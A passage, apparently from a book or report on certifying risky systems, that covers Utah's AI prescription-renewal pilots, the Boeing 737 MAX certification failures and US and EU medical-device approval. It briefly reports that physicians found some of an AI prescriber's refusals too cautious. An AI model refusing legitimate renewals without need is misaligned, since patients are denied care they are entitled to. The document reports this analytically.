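| Who acts | The duty manager, without needing anyone's agreement |
| How fast | Within an hour of seeing the count |
| Fallback | The old software, which dispatchers practise with every month |
| Restart | The chief executive decides after the independent assessor reports |

Stopping the system should be easier than restarting it, because a duty manager who needs the chief executive's agreement at three in the morning will probably wait until nine. The service should also look into a sudden fall in the count, because the nurses may have stopped checking.

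### Why withdrawal is harder than refusal

Refusing approval at the start leaves the control rooms unchanged, but two years after an approval, the old software and the staff who knew it may be gone. Utah's patients may be starting to depend on AI too. Doctronic's co-chief executive, Matt Pavelle, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts", with many people returning almost immediately to renew a second or third drug. Some of them could run out of medicine if the service stopped suddenly.

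Critics also have a harder job after launch. In an April 2026 letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for Utah to suspend the Doctronic pilot immediately and complained that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live. State officials declined because a physician was still reviewing every refill, but they kept the power to modify or cancel the pilot (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That was a reasonable answer on safety at that stage, but if officials had consulted the board earlier, they would have had to answer its doubts before any patient used the system. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

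A fallback also needs enough capacity. If Nolla issued 1,000 prescriptions a week and two physicians each spent four minutes on every one, full review would take 133 hours a week, the work of more than three full-time physicians. A company that had been paying only for monthly audits could not hire them right away. The state could cap the number of patients at what the fallback can handle, but this would reduce the savings that make the AI attractive.

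Unless someone has planned for an interruption, users face delays and worse care when a system is suddenly withdrawn. When regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, they disrupted airlines and their passengers. Utah requires companies to carry malpractice insurance, but this would not normally pay to find thousands of patients another doctor. A regulator could require the developer to deposit money for that purpose before release.

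If the developer pays for the fallback only when permission is withdrawn, it has a reason to hide bad news. Making the developer pay for the fallback from the first day is safer, because switching to it later adds little cost. Utah has also protected itself legally by having its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy state that it may end an agreement at any time and for any reason, and that a participant has no property right in staying.

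### Dynamic certification

*Dynamic certification* extends staged release over a system's whole life. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (2024) describes a process in which regulators approve narrow uses in particular settings, gather evidence about "nearby" uses, and widen the permission as appropriate. The paper compares this with drug approval, in which a new medicine usually starts with a narrow use. The method is meant for systems that need some control even though nobody can guarantee their safety or performance. It would also suit a verified system whose proof depends on uncertain assumptions about the world.

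Much depends on what counts as nearby. Treating acne on the back is close to treating it on the face. Prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects, is also close in that the patients and diagnosis are similar, but a mistake could do far more harm. Regulators should therefore judge distance by the worst plausible error as well as by how similar the task looks.

Regulators should be able to narrow permission as well as widen it, as Utah has done with Doctronic. Originally, the company could move beyond full physician review after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medications needs its own 250. With ten equal groups, the old rule would have provided only 25 cases for each. The state also removed flecainide (which treats abnormal heart rhythms) and butalbital (a barbiturate) from the list.

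Companies have a commercial reason to ask for wider permission, but hardly anyone has a reason to ask regulators to narrow it. A regulator can correct for this by letting each expansion expire unless the company supplies new evidence to support it.

### Does staged release experiment on the public?

Critics can fairly call staged release an experiment, since officials expose people to a system partly to find out what it does. The Utah Department of Commerce calls each agreement "a controlled test". Medical researchers normally need approval from an ethics committee and informed consent from each participant before testing a treatment.

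Releasing the system to everybody at once would also be an experiment, involving more people. In the Nolla pilot, the first patients get the most protection because two physicians check each of their prescriptions. The risk grows in later stages as the physicians become less involved. Nolla's patients choose to use the service, unlike pedestrians who encounter robotaxis. But that choice is less free for someone who cannot afford a dermatologist, since Nolla's service starts at $4.99 a month.

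The objection is strongest when nobody learns much from the risk. A pilot without a comparison group cannot show whether patients do better than they would have with ordinary care. In March 2026 *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) criticised the Doctronic pilot for having no plans to publish its findings or undergo independent evaluation. Utah has since published results and arranged outside review, which answers much of this criticism. Participants should also know which stage they are in and whether a physician will see their case before they get the medicine.

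### How conditions fail

Some conditions fail because nobody checks them. The Utah office says it verifies companies' key figures, but its workload is growing. Vaidya (2026) reported three new pilots in October in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*. The five companies the office now names would together send it about 60 monthly reports and 20 quarterly ones a year. Even a careful audit can miss serious errors. If an AI makes a serious error in one of every 200 prescriptions and issues 300 a month, an audit of 30 prescriptions has only a 14 per cent chance of including an error.

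Temporary permissions can also become permanent without anyone deciding they should. Utah allows pilots to run for 12 months, with up to two one-year extensions. A company's annual report, which can include a request for an extension, is due by the end of the 11th month, so officials have about a month to check it. If they run out of time, extending the pilot will be easier than telling its patients to go elsewhere. Doctronic's first term ended in October 2026, and the office had said that any continuation would need a decision. The office should publish its reasons for whatever it decided.

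The proper way to make a permission permanent is to change the law. *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes a draft that the Utah office posted on 24 November for the legislature's 2027 session. The draft defines "meaningful review" as a licensed provider's evaluation of a specific output for a specific person before the output reaches the patient. The reviews in Nolla's second and third stages would not qualify, since they happen afterwards. The draft appeared about seven weeks after Nolla's approval, so lawmakers should wait for the pilot's results before settling the rules for AI that works without such review.

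Frequent updates can defeat a staged release. If 200 patients join each month and the developer changes the model every two months, no version reaches 500 patients. Regulators can require the developer to freeze the model during a pilot, or agree beforehand which changes need no new approval, as they do for some medical devices. The direction of a change matters as well as its size. Doctronic's other co-chief executive, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians had found some of its refusals too cautious. Patients may well benefit, but the physicians' agreement with the cautious version is weak evidence for a less cautious one. If a change lets the AI treat patients it would previously have referred to a physician, the count for those patients should restart at zero.

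## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft regulators also have to decide how much of an aircraft's record still counts after the manufacturer changes the design. American officials first approved the Boeing 737 in 1967. In March 2017 they approved the 737 MAX 8 as an amendment to the original 737 certificate, although it had new engines and a new software function called MCAS. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing all 346 people on board the two flights. On both flights, MCAS had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor.

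### How an airliner gets approved

The manufacturer and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first agree on the certification basis, a list of the rules the design must meet and the version of each rule that applies. A wholly new design must meet the latest versions. A company that changes an approved design can keep older versions for the parts it leaves alone, and sometimes for other parts if meeting the latest version would be impractical or add little safety.

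The MAX's list of certification rules combined rules from 1967, rules in force when Boeing applied in 2012, and rules from the years between, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA set up this international panel after the crashes. Keeping old rules saves money and preserves parts with a long record in service, but the panel found no criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety improvements.

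Engineers next work out how each function could fail and classify the failures by their effects. The class determines how rare a failure must be:

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or discomfort for passengers | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A large loss of safety margin, with serious injury or death for a few people | 1 in 10 million |
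| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion, and no single fault may cause it |

The company then shows compliance with each rule through tests, calculations and inspections. The FAA, or someone acting for it, examines this evidence and makes a finding that the design complies. When the findings are complete, the FAA issues a type certificate for the design, or an amended one for a changed design. A separate FAA group decides how much training pilots need.

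Each aircraft that leaves the factory also needs its own airworthiness certificate, which, according to the FAA (2026), confirms that the aircraft is safe to operate.

### Why the FAA lets Boeing approve its own work

Boeing's employees make many of these findings. The FAA authorises a unit inside the company to act on its behalf and supervises that unit's work. In March 2019 the agency's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all the delegated work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. Delegation also gives the FAA access to people who know the aircraft better than the agency's own engineers do.

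Most aviation authorities delegate in some form, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not consider the amount of delegation unsafe in itself. It found that the FAA had delegated a high percentage of the MAX findings while its office for overseeing Boeing was short of experienced engineers. Some of the office's engineers knew little about key technical aspects of the aircraft. The same few people had to oversee Boeing and make the findings that the FAA had kept for itself.

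Boeing employees who make findings for the government still depend on the company for their careers. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, 39 per cent of these employees reported undue pressure.

The accident record is nevertheless very good. When the panel wrote in 2019, the five-year world average was one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and American airlines had lost one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. The American run ended in January 2025, when an army helicopter and a regional jet collided over Washington, but the jet's design was not to blame. Part of the credit for the record belongs to pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers, who also became better at preventing accidents, but a system that routinely approved dangerous designs could hardly have produced it.

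### What MCAS did, and how it grew

The MAX's engines are larger than those of earlier 737s and sit further forward and higher. At a high angle of attack, when the wing meets the air at a steep angle, the engines produce extra lift that tends to raise the nose. The control column then becomes lighter to pull, although the rules require it to become heavier as the aircraft approaches a stall. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) corrected this by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

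Boeing first designed MCAS for tight, high-speed turns that airline pilots almost never fly. Flight tests then exposed a similar problem at low speed, so in 2016 engineers expanded the function:

| | Original design | Certified design |
|---|---|---|
| When it could act | High-speed turns | Low speeds as well |
| What triggered it | High angle of attack and strong g-forces | High angle of attack alone, from one sensor |
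| Largest movement each time | 0.6 degrees | 2.5 degrees |

MCAS moved the stabiliser at about 0.27 degrees per second, so a full activation took just over nine seconds. If a pilot reversed it with the switches on the control column, MCAS waited five seconds and started again, as long as the sensor reading stayed high. Two uncorrected full activations would move the stabiliser through most of its nose-down range.

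Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS as major in normal flight and as hazardous only in extreme manoeuvres. The hazard table kept the old limit on stabiliser movement after the redesign. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) quotes a December 2018 presentation to the FAA in which Boeing said it had not needed to repeat its analysis of single and multiple failures. Boeing had considered repeated activation no worse than a single one. It had also identified false sensor readings as a possibility but, on the basis of "engineering judgment", had not analysed them.

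The "major" label made the single sensor permissible and set a very lenient limit on unwanted activations. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could have 144 of them a year and stay within that limit, so passengers would be safe only if pilots almost never failed to cope.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the fault and immediately trim away the heavy control forces. FAA guidance gave pilots four seconds to recognise and react to a runaway stabiliser (one that keeps moving when nobody has commanded it). In late 2012, more than three years before the redesign, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to do so in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

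Boeing mentioned this test in at least six internal documents, but House investigators found no evidence that the company told its customers or the FAA. The one slow response should have prompted more tests, especially once MCAS could move the stabiliser four times as far, though it doesn't show how often airline crews would fail.

Boeing's simulator tests were too easy. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in 2019 that the tests reproduced the stabiliser's movement without the other effects of a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. On a real flight, the faulty sensor could also make the control column shake to warn of a stall and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. Pilots would have to work out which warnings to believe while MCAS was pushing the nose down.

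### What the FAA did not know or did not connect

In 2020 the Department of Transportation's inspector general reported that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the MCAS redesign, while key certification engineers and the group responsible for pilot training said they did not. In March 2016 Boeing asked the training group to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the group agreed. In a 2021 settlement of a criminal case, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the training group. A jury acquitted one of them in 2022.

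The rule for changed designs also directed attention away from the danger, because it covered changes and the areas they affected, and Boeing had not changed the angle-of-attack sensors. A false reading could confuse a crew on the previous 737, but on the MAX it could also make the newly added MCAS move the stabiliser. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that manufacturers also examine unchanged parts that can affect a change. It found that nobody had designed tests of how people would interact with MCAS, and that the documents Boeing gave the FAA never evaluated the function as a whole.

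The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that MCAS did not meet Boeing's own design requirements. Validation also failed, as at Warsaw in 1993, because Boeing's assumptions about pilots did not fit a real emergency. After the first crash, Boeing and the FAA reviewed the certification of MCAS and found no violations. The House committee's Democratic staff, who wrote its report, argued that two crashes of a compliant aircraft proved the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed. The international panel agreed that compliance does not guarantee safety, but it wanted the FAA to recheck whether the MAX had complied with several regulations.

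### The two crashes

A repair shop in Florida had miscalibrated the replacement sensor on the Lion Air aircraft by about 21 degrees. The fault appeared on the flight before the accident, when a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew identify the stabiliser problem and switch off its motor. They landed safely. The next day, another crew countered more than 20 MCAS activations before losing control.

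Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors, including Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on one sensor, and information missing from the manual, as well as poor maintenance records and poor coordination in the cockpit.

The Ethiopian Airlines crew had received instructions by then, and they switched off the stabiliser motor. But the aircraft was flying so fast that they could not turn the stabiliser by hand. They switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. American and French investigators later objected that the Ethiopian final report gave too little attention to the crew's handling of speed and thrust. That criticism may be fair, but a designer should expect such mistakes from people dealing with several alarms shortly after take-off.

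### An estimate of 15 more crashes

On 3 December 2018, five weeks after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated the risk of leaving MCAS unchanged. Marco News' *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) puts the estimate at 15.4 fatal accidents over about 45 years, for a fleet growing to 4,800 aircraft. According to AINonline's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019), the FAA assumed that 99 of every 100 crews would respond correctly within ten seconds.

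If one crew in 100 fails and each failure destroys an aircraft, 15.4 accidents correspond to about 1,540 malfunctions. If each aircraft flies 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, the fleet flies 360 million hours in total. The malfunction rate is then one every 234,000 hours, well within the limit for a major failure, but the crash rate is one every 23 million hours, about 40 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. MCAS could therefore have met the requirement for the class Boeing chose and still caused 15 crashes.

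The lifetime figure looks alarming, but Boeing was already working on new software. On 27 November a Boeing official had told American Airlines pilots that a fix might take about six weeks. To estimate the danger in the meantime, suppose that 300 aircraft flew for six months, or 150 aircraft-years. The expected number of crashes is

15.4 ÷ (4,800 × 25) × 150 ≈ 0.019

which is about a 2 per cent chance of a crash. The result depends heavily on the assumption about crews:

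| Crews who fail | Crashes over the fleet's life | Chance of a crash within six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 15 | 2% |
| 1 in 10 | 154 | 18% |
| 1 in 4 | 385 | 38% |

Two crews were known to have faced the fault by then, and one had crashed. If one crew in 100 failed, as the FAA assumed, the chance of at least one failure in two attempts would be about 2 per cent. This comparison exaggerates the case against the FAA's figure, because the crash prompted people to look for the fault, and other crews might have coped without anyone noticing. But it was a good reason to calculate the risk with a much higher failure rate as well.

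### The interim measure

Until the new software was ready, the FAA relied on an emergency directive it had issued on 7 November. The directive listed nine possible signs of a false reading and told pilots to use the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser. It did not mention MCAS. The agency's engineers had included the name in a draft, but the FAA removed it, later explaining that pilots might try to troubleshoot an unfamiliar system instead of following the procedure.

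Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, disagreed, calling the directive clearly insufficient in written answers quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. It didn't explain how MCAS used the sensor or require any training, and the signs differed from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser. One of the nine signs was an alert that did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing described MCAS to airlines three days after the directive, when they pressed for information, but this gave pilots no practice.

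A more basic weakness was that the directive, like the design and the risk estimate, assumed that pilots would respond correctly. If they did not, all three failed together. The FAA had options between relying on a notice and grounding the aircraft. It could have named MCAS and required a simulator session with all the warnings active, which would also have shown how many crews failed to respond correctly.

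### Who accepted the risk

The FAA prepared the estimate for an internal corrective action board in December. When the document became public a year later, the agency's new head, Stephen Dickson, defended the decision to let the aircraft keep flying. He said the FAA had believed the emergency directive was enough, according to Aerospace America. Boeing said the FAA had agreed that the interim measures "sufficed to allow continued operation", according to TravelPulse's *Document Shows FAA Predicted More Fatal Boeing 737 MAX Crashes*.

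Both accounts describe an agreement between organisations, not a decision by a named official. The US military's risk matrix would have required someone of suitable rank to sign for the remaining risk, and the representative of the aircraft's users to agree. No passenger group had such a role at the FAA.

A National Academies panel examined the FAA's risk assessment method in 2022 and made 13 recommendations. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* reports that the agency declined to discuss the 2018 estimate with the panel. That refusal made it harder for outsiders to separate faults in the method from faults in how officials used it.

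### The order of the groundings

After the Ethiopian crash, other countries withdrew permission before the United States did:

| Date in March 2019 | Who grounded the MAX |
|---|---|
| 11 | China, then Indonesia |
| 12 | Singapore, Australia, Britain and the European Union, followed late in the day by India |
| 13 | Canada, then the United States |

On 12 March the FAA still said it had no basis for grounding the aircraft. It changed its position the next day, citing evidence from the crash site and satellite data showing that the two flights had followed similar paths. AirInsight criticised the agency for being among the last to act.

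The number of crashes alone was not conclusive evidence that the 737 MAX was unsafe. ProgramBusiness' *FAA Knew Boeing's 737 MAX Was Risky but Allowed Flights* reports an unofficial industry estimate of about two catastrophic accidents per million MAX flights. A new aircraft with the world's average crash rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of two or more crashes in its first million flights. But the FAA already knew of a fault that could cause a second crash, and the Ethiopian aircraft had dived soon after take-off, like the first aircraft to crash. China grounded the MAX because of that resemblance. The FAA waited two more days for data to confirm it, and any flights in that time risked another crash for very little benefit.

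The FAA grounded the MAX for 20 months. The FAA (2021) listed the software's reliance on a single sensor and its repeated commands first among the safety issues. The revised software compares both sensors, acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and leaves pilots enough control to overcome it by pulling on the column. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator.

### John Downer's argument about experience

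The sociologist John Downer argues in *Rational Accidents* (2024) that tests and calculations cannot establish the extreme reliability that regulators demand of airliners. Engineers must always judge whether a test is similar enough to real use. To test an engine against birds, for example, they have to choose the size, number and speed of the birds, and specialists disagree about which choices are realistic. Yet modern airliners have proved extraordinarily reliable, so something other than tests and calculations must explain their reliability.

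Downer argues that manufacturers change their designs slowly, accumulate enormous numbers of flight hours on them and learn from each accident. In his view, regulators can trust a new airliner mainly because it resembles older ones whose record they know. The safety calculations express that confidence, but its source is the record of the older aircraft.

*FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Boeing flew the MAX 10, the largest MAX, for more than 2,000 hours in testing before certification. By the 3/*n* rule, 2,000 hours without a catastrophic failure would show only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 700 hours. Confidence that the rate is lower has to come from analysis and the record of other 737s.

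Estimated failure rates can also be badly wrong when a design is new. Boeing had estimated that the lithium-ion batteries on its 787 would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. By January 2013, two batteries had failed in fewer than 100,000 fleet flight hours, which was at least 200 times the estimated rate.

One reply is that conventional analysis, done properly, would have caught the fault in MCAS. If Boeing had classified an unwanted activation as catastrophic, the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe would have prohibited a design that relied on one sensor. Engineers already knew that sensors fail, without needing billions of flight hours to show it. The analysis would not have needed an accurate failure probability either, because the rule requires a second line of defence whatever the probability is.

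Downer could answer that the classification depended on a judgement about pilots, which came from experience with older aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had reused data and assumptions from an earlier configuration without checking closely enough that they still applied. Long experience had made those assumptions seem safer than they were. So Downer seems right about where confidence in the very small numbers comes from, but his critics are right that analysis can find dangerous designs without producing such a number. Similarity to older aircraft can also mislead, as it did on the MAX, where an old sensor became dangerous when engineers connected it to a new function.

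Even a careful calculation is therefore weak evidence that a system without a long record has a failure rate of one in a billion. Operators can gain experience with the system through limited use, as long as failures are survivable and people report them. If even one failure would be intolerable, that experience would come too late, and it is safer to physically limit what the system can do, or not to use it.

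### The 2020 reform law

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. It requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including changes to systems that act without a pilot's command. It restricts the FAA from delegating certification of the most critical features until it has checked the assumptions about how pilots will behave. The Act gives the FAA a say in who may make findings on its behalf, and penalises managers who interfere with those people.

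Each of these provisions addresses a failure in the MAX's certification, but little has been done to measure whether they work. New designs are rare and fatal design faults are rarer still, so accident counts won't settle the question for many years. A panel required by the law reported in 2024 that Boeing had reorganised the unit that acts for the FAA, which reduced managers' opportunities to interfere, but that retaliation was still possible.

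Certifying a design does not ensure that the factory builds it correctly. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight because workers had left out the bolts that held it. The FAA limited production to 38 aircraft a month, and in September 2025 it proposed fines of $3.1 million for safety violations (AP News, *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*, 2025). The agency alleged that a Boeing employee had pressed a member of the delegated unit to approve a MAX that did not meet the standards, so that Boeing could deliver it on time.

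Later that month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some airworthiness certificates, a power the agency had taken away in 2019. Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for MAX and 787 aircraft in alternating weeks. After eight months, the FAA reported comparable quality findings in Boeing's weeks and its own, and from 20 July 2026 it let Boeing issue all the certificates for both models.

Alternating the weeks was a sensible experiment, and few regulators test delegation so directly. But Boeing's staff knew that the FAA was comparing them, so they may have been unusually careful, and the announcement gave no counts of defects. The experiment tested how well Boeing checks finished aircraft, not whether its employees would challenge a bad design. *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, said the goal was to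 be "more collaborative in the decision-making process" without softening the requirements. Two months earlier, the agency had backed an increase in production to 47 aircraft a month.

The best evidence that the FAA has become stricter about design comes from the last two MAX variants. The FAA certified the small MAX 7 on 3 August 2026. The FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments and human factors. It also said it had required Boeing to redesign the engine anti-ice system, which could overheat and weaken the surrounding structure. Boeing had earlier asked for a temporary exemption from that requirement but withdrew the request after the panel blowout.

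The MAX 10 followed on 20 October. Ryan describes it as the first commercial aircraft certified under the full requirements of the 2020 law, though Congress had relaxed one of them. The law would have stopped the FAA from certifying aircraft without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022. Congress lifted that deadline for the MAX 7 and MAX 10 and required other improvements instead, including better protection against false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Newly certificated 737s must have these improvements from October 2027, and airlines have until October 2029, 11 years after the Lion Air crash, to add them to MAX aircraft already in service.

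## Medical devices and the hospitals that use them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has far less time for each decision about a medical device than the FAA has for a new airliner design. The FAA reviews only a few such designs in a decade and can spend years on each one. In its report on 2025, the FDA counted 21,780 device submissions of all kinds and 264,670 devices that it regulates.

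A device passes two gates before it reaches a patient. First a regulator, or a body acting for one, decides whether a company may sell it for a stated use. Then a hospital or clinician decides whether to use it. If someone at the hospital checks the device, they can catch problems missed at the first gate, because they know the hospital's patients and staff.

### Three routes to the American market

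Many of the simplest devices, such as bandages, need no FDA review before sale. For most others, there are three main routes:

| Route | When a company uses it | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Premarket approval (PMA) | The device is high-risk, such as a heart valve | Reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective |
| De Novo classification | The device is new in kind but carries low or moderate risk | The same, with controls suited to the lower risk |
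| 510(k) clearance | A similar device is already on the market | "Substantial equivalence" to the earlier device, called the predicate |

The FDA clears roughly 3,000 devices a year through the 510(k) pathway and grants only a few dozen new premarket approvals. Officials in the agency's device centre sign these decisions, usually those in the office that did the review. MedTech Dive reports that the centre authorised 124 novel devices in 2025, up from 120 in 2024.

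FDA's *Review of the ReGen Menaflex* (2009), an internal inquiry into a disputed knee implant, explains how the standards differ. For a PMA, reviewers weigh the device's probable benefits against its probable risks. For a 510(k), they compare the device with its predicate, which must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the company must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different safety questions.

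Relying on a new device's similarity to a predicate is sensible for a new model of thermometer. Regulators do something similar with airliners in Downer's account, trusting a new design because it is close to older ones with a good record. A predicate, however, doesn't need a good record. It only has to be legally on the market, and it may have got there by resembling another device.

### Europe's notified bodies

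In the European Union, the manufacturer of a medical device signs a declaration that the device meets the law, and no central agency has to approve most devices. For all but the lowest-risk devices, the manufacturer first needs a certificate from a notified body, usually a private firm that a national government has designated for the work. The manufacturer chooses and pays the notified body.

*Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), from Team-NB, the notified bodies' association, reports 17,260 certificates under the current regulations by the end of 2025. Two of the 41 members had issued more than 1,000 each, and 33 had issued fewer than 300 each.

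Notified bodies rarely refuse an application. By February 2025 they had received 28,489 applications under the main device regulation, issued 12,177 certificates and refused 650 applications, about 5 per cent of those they had decided, according to *Survey of Notified Bodies on the Certification Procedure for Medical Devices*. The main reasons for refusal were that the application was incomplete (39 per cent) or outside what the notified body was allowed to assess (26 per cent), according to IPN's *New EC survey reveals slow progress in MDR and IVDR certifications*. So most refusals did not involve a finding that the device was unsafe. The low refusal rate doesn't prove that notified bodies are lenient, since a manufacturer can fix a fault during the review or withdraw the application.

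### PIP: good paperwork and the wrong silicone

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. The fraud came to light in 2010. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reports that the fraud affected about 300,000 women in as many as 65 countries, and that a British report found the implants ruptured twice as often as others.

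PIP's notified body was the German firm TÜV Rheinland. The firm states in *PIP breast implants* (2023) that it certified PIP's quality management system, as EU rules required, and never tested the implants. PIP gave the auditors complete documents describing the approved gel and hid the signs of any other gel. PIP's founder later received a four-year prison sentence, notably for defrauding TÜV.

Courts have disagreed about whether TÜV should have noticed. In 2021 a French appeals court held that TÜV should have seen that the amount of approved gel PIP bought didn't match the number of implants it made. For example, a company that made 100,000 implants a year with 300 grams of gel in each would need 30 tonnes of gel, so an auditor who found invoices for only 10 tonnes would know that something was wrong without cutting open an implant. The court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 each to more than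 13,000 women. A French court also criticised TÜV for never visiting PIP unannounced, according to the law firm CMS's summary, *French PIP/TÜV decision*.

German courts dismissed every claim, in more than 240 decisions. France's highest court issued four decisions in the dispute in May 2023 (TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023)). That November, TÜV said it expected the French litigation to continue.

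The press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) helps explain how a certifier could follow the rules and miss the fraud. Under the law at the time, a notified body had no general duty to inspect without warning, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records, though it had to act if evidence suggested that a device broke the rules.

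The current EU regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires an unannounced audit, including tests on samples, at least once every five years. PIP would have found such audits harder to pass, but a company can still go almost five years without one.

### Metal-on-metal hips and 95 ancestors

Most artificial hips have a ball that turns in a plastic-lined cup. Some manufacturers made both surfaces of metal, hoping they would last longer. One such hip, DePuy's ASR XL, went on sale in the United States in 2005 through the 510(k) route, without a clinical trial.

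In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the implant's predicates, those devices' own predicates and so on, and counted 95 devices. *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), an announcement from Redberg's university, UCSF, explains that a company may use even a recalled device as a predicate if the recall was voluntary and no court has found the device misbranded. It also reports that the rate of repair surgery for metal-on-metal hips was often at least four times the rate for traditional ones.

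Long ancestries are normal. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. Half of them had at least 33 ancestors, spread over about seven generations on average, and one had 165. Small differences can add up over that many generations, as they could with repeated updates to the emergency-call AI. A company can also compare different parts of its device with different predicates, even if nobody has tested those parts together.

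FDA's *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* reports that failed hips had worn more than the laboratory tests submitted for clearance predicted, partly because in some patients the ball pressed mainly on the rim of the cup. The tests had a validation problem, because they did not reproduce some of the loads on an implant in the body. The FDA has since helped develop harsher tests.

Australia's joint registry, which tracks hip replacements and repeat operations, provided evidence U.S. regulators had not asked for. After nine months, its data showed that the ASR hip implant had a high rate of repeat surgery, according to Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, as quoted by the professional society RAPS. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide in 2010. Since May 2016, the FDA has required premarket approval for all metal-on-metal total hips, and it lists none that have received approval.

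### Menaflex: clearing a device and failing to take it back

Menaflex was a collagen scaffold for repairing the meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the knee. In the early 1990s, FDA reviewers told its maker, ReGen Biologics, that the device would probably need premarket approval. ReGen started a randomised trial comparing the scaffold with the usual operation, which removes the damaged part of the meniscus. The reviewers concluded that early results did not support the scaffold's effectiveness.

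Meanwhile the FDA was clearing surgical meshes for more parts of the body, including the shoulder. In 2005 ReGen applied through 510(k) instead, presenting Menaflex as another mesh. The FDA refused in 2006 and again in 2007. In its second refusal, the FDA noted that patients had more tissue in the knee a year after surgery but had shown no improvement in pain or function compared with patients who had the usual operation.

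Members of Congress then began calling the FDA, and the head of its legislative office described the pressure as the most extreme he had seen. The FDA's commissioner met with ReGen and pressed for a quick decision on a third application. An advisory panel met in November 2008 after about half the usual preparation time. At ReGen's request, the director of the device centre did not let the reviewers who knew the device speak. Most of the panel thought Menaflex was about as safe and effective as its predicates. The reviewers got two days to reconsider, and all still recommended refusal. The director cleared the device on 18 December and dated his explanation 20 December.

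The problem was partly political and partly legal. The FDA's inquiry found no sign that anyone had asked the reviewers to change their recommendations, and could not establish that silencing them had changed the panel's view. The agency's own lawyers had also advised that ReGen was right about the law. A 510(k) applicant had to match a predicate, but did not have to show a clinical benefit or do as well as the usual operation. One of ReGen's most important predicates, a shoulder mesh, was easy to match because there was little evidence that it was effective. The reviewers wanted to know whether patients would be better off, but the 510(k) decision depended on how Menaflex compared with 11 other products.

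In October 2010 the FDA decided that it had made a mistake and announced that it would rescind the clearance. AORN's *FDA to Rescind Marketing Clearance for Menaflex Collagen Scaffold* reports that a new team of scientists had found that the device differed from its predicates in purpose and technology. ReGen sued, and a court of appeals ruled against the FDA in September 2014. The judges held that Congress had provided a formal procedure for moving a device into a stricter class, and that the agency could not avoid it by rescinding a clearance (Mullen, 2014, *Court of Appeals Holds that FDA Does Not Have Inherent Authority*). One judge dissented, arguing that the FDA had always been able to correct its own errors.

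Congress had simplified the formal procedure in 2012, but the case shows why the original approval should include permission to withdraw, as it does in Utah's prescribing pilots.

### Do recalls show which route is safer?

Critics of 510(k) often cite recalls. Diana Zuckerman and colleagues studied 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA classed as most serious, and found that about 71 per cent involved devices cleared through 510(k). *An Analysis of Foot and Ankle Device Recalls* likewise found that an overwhelming majority of those recalls involved 510(k) devices.

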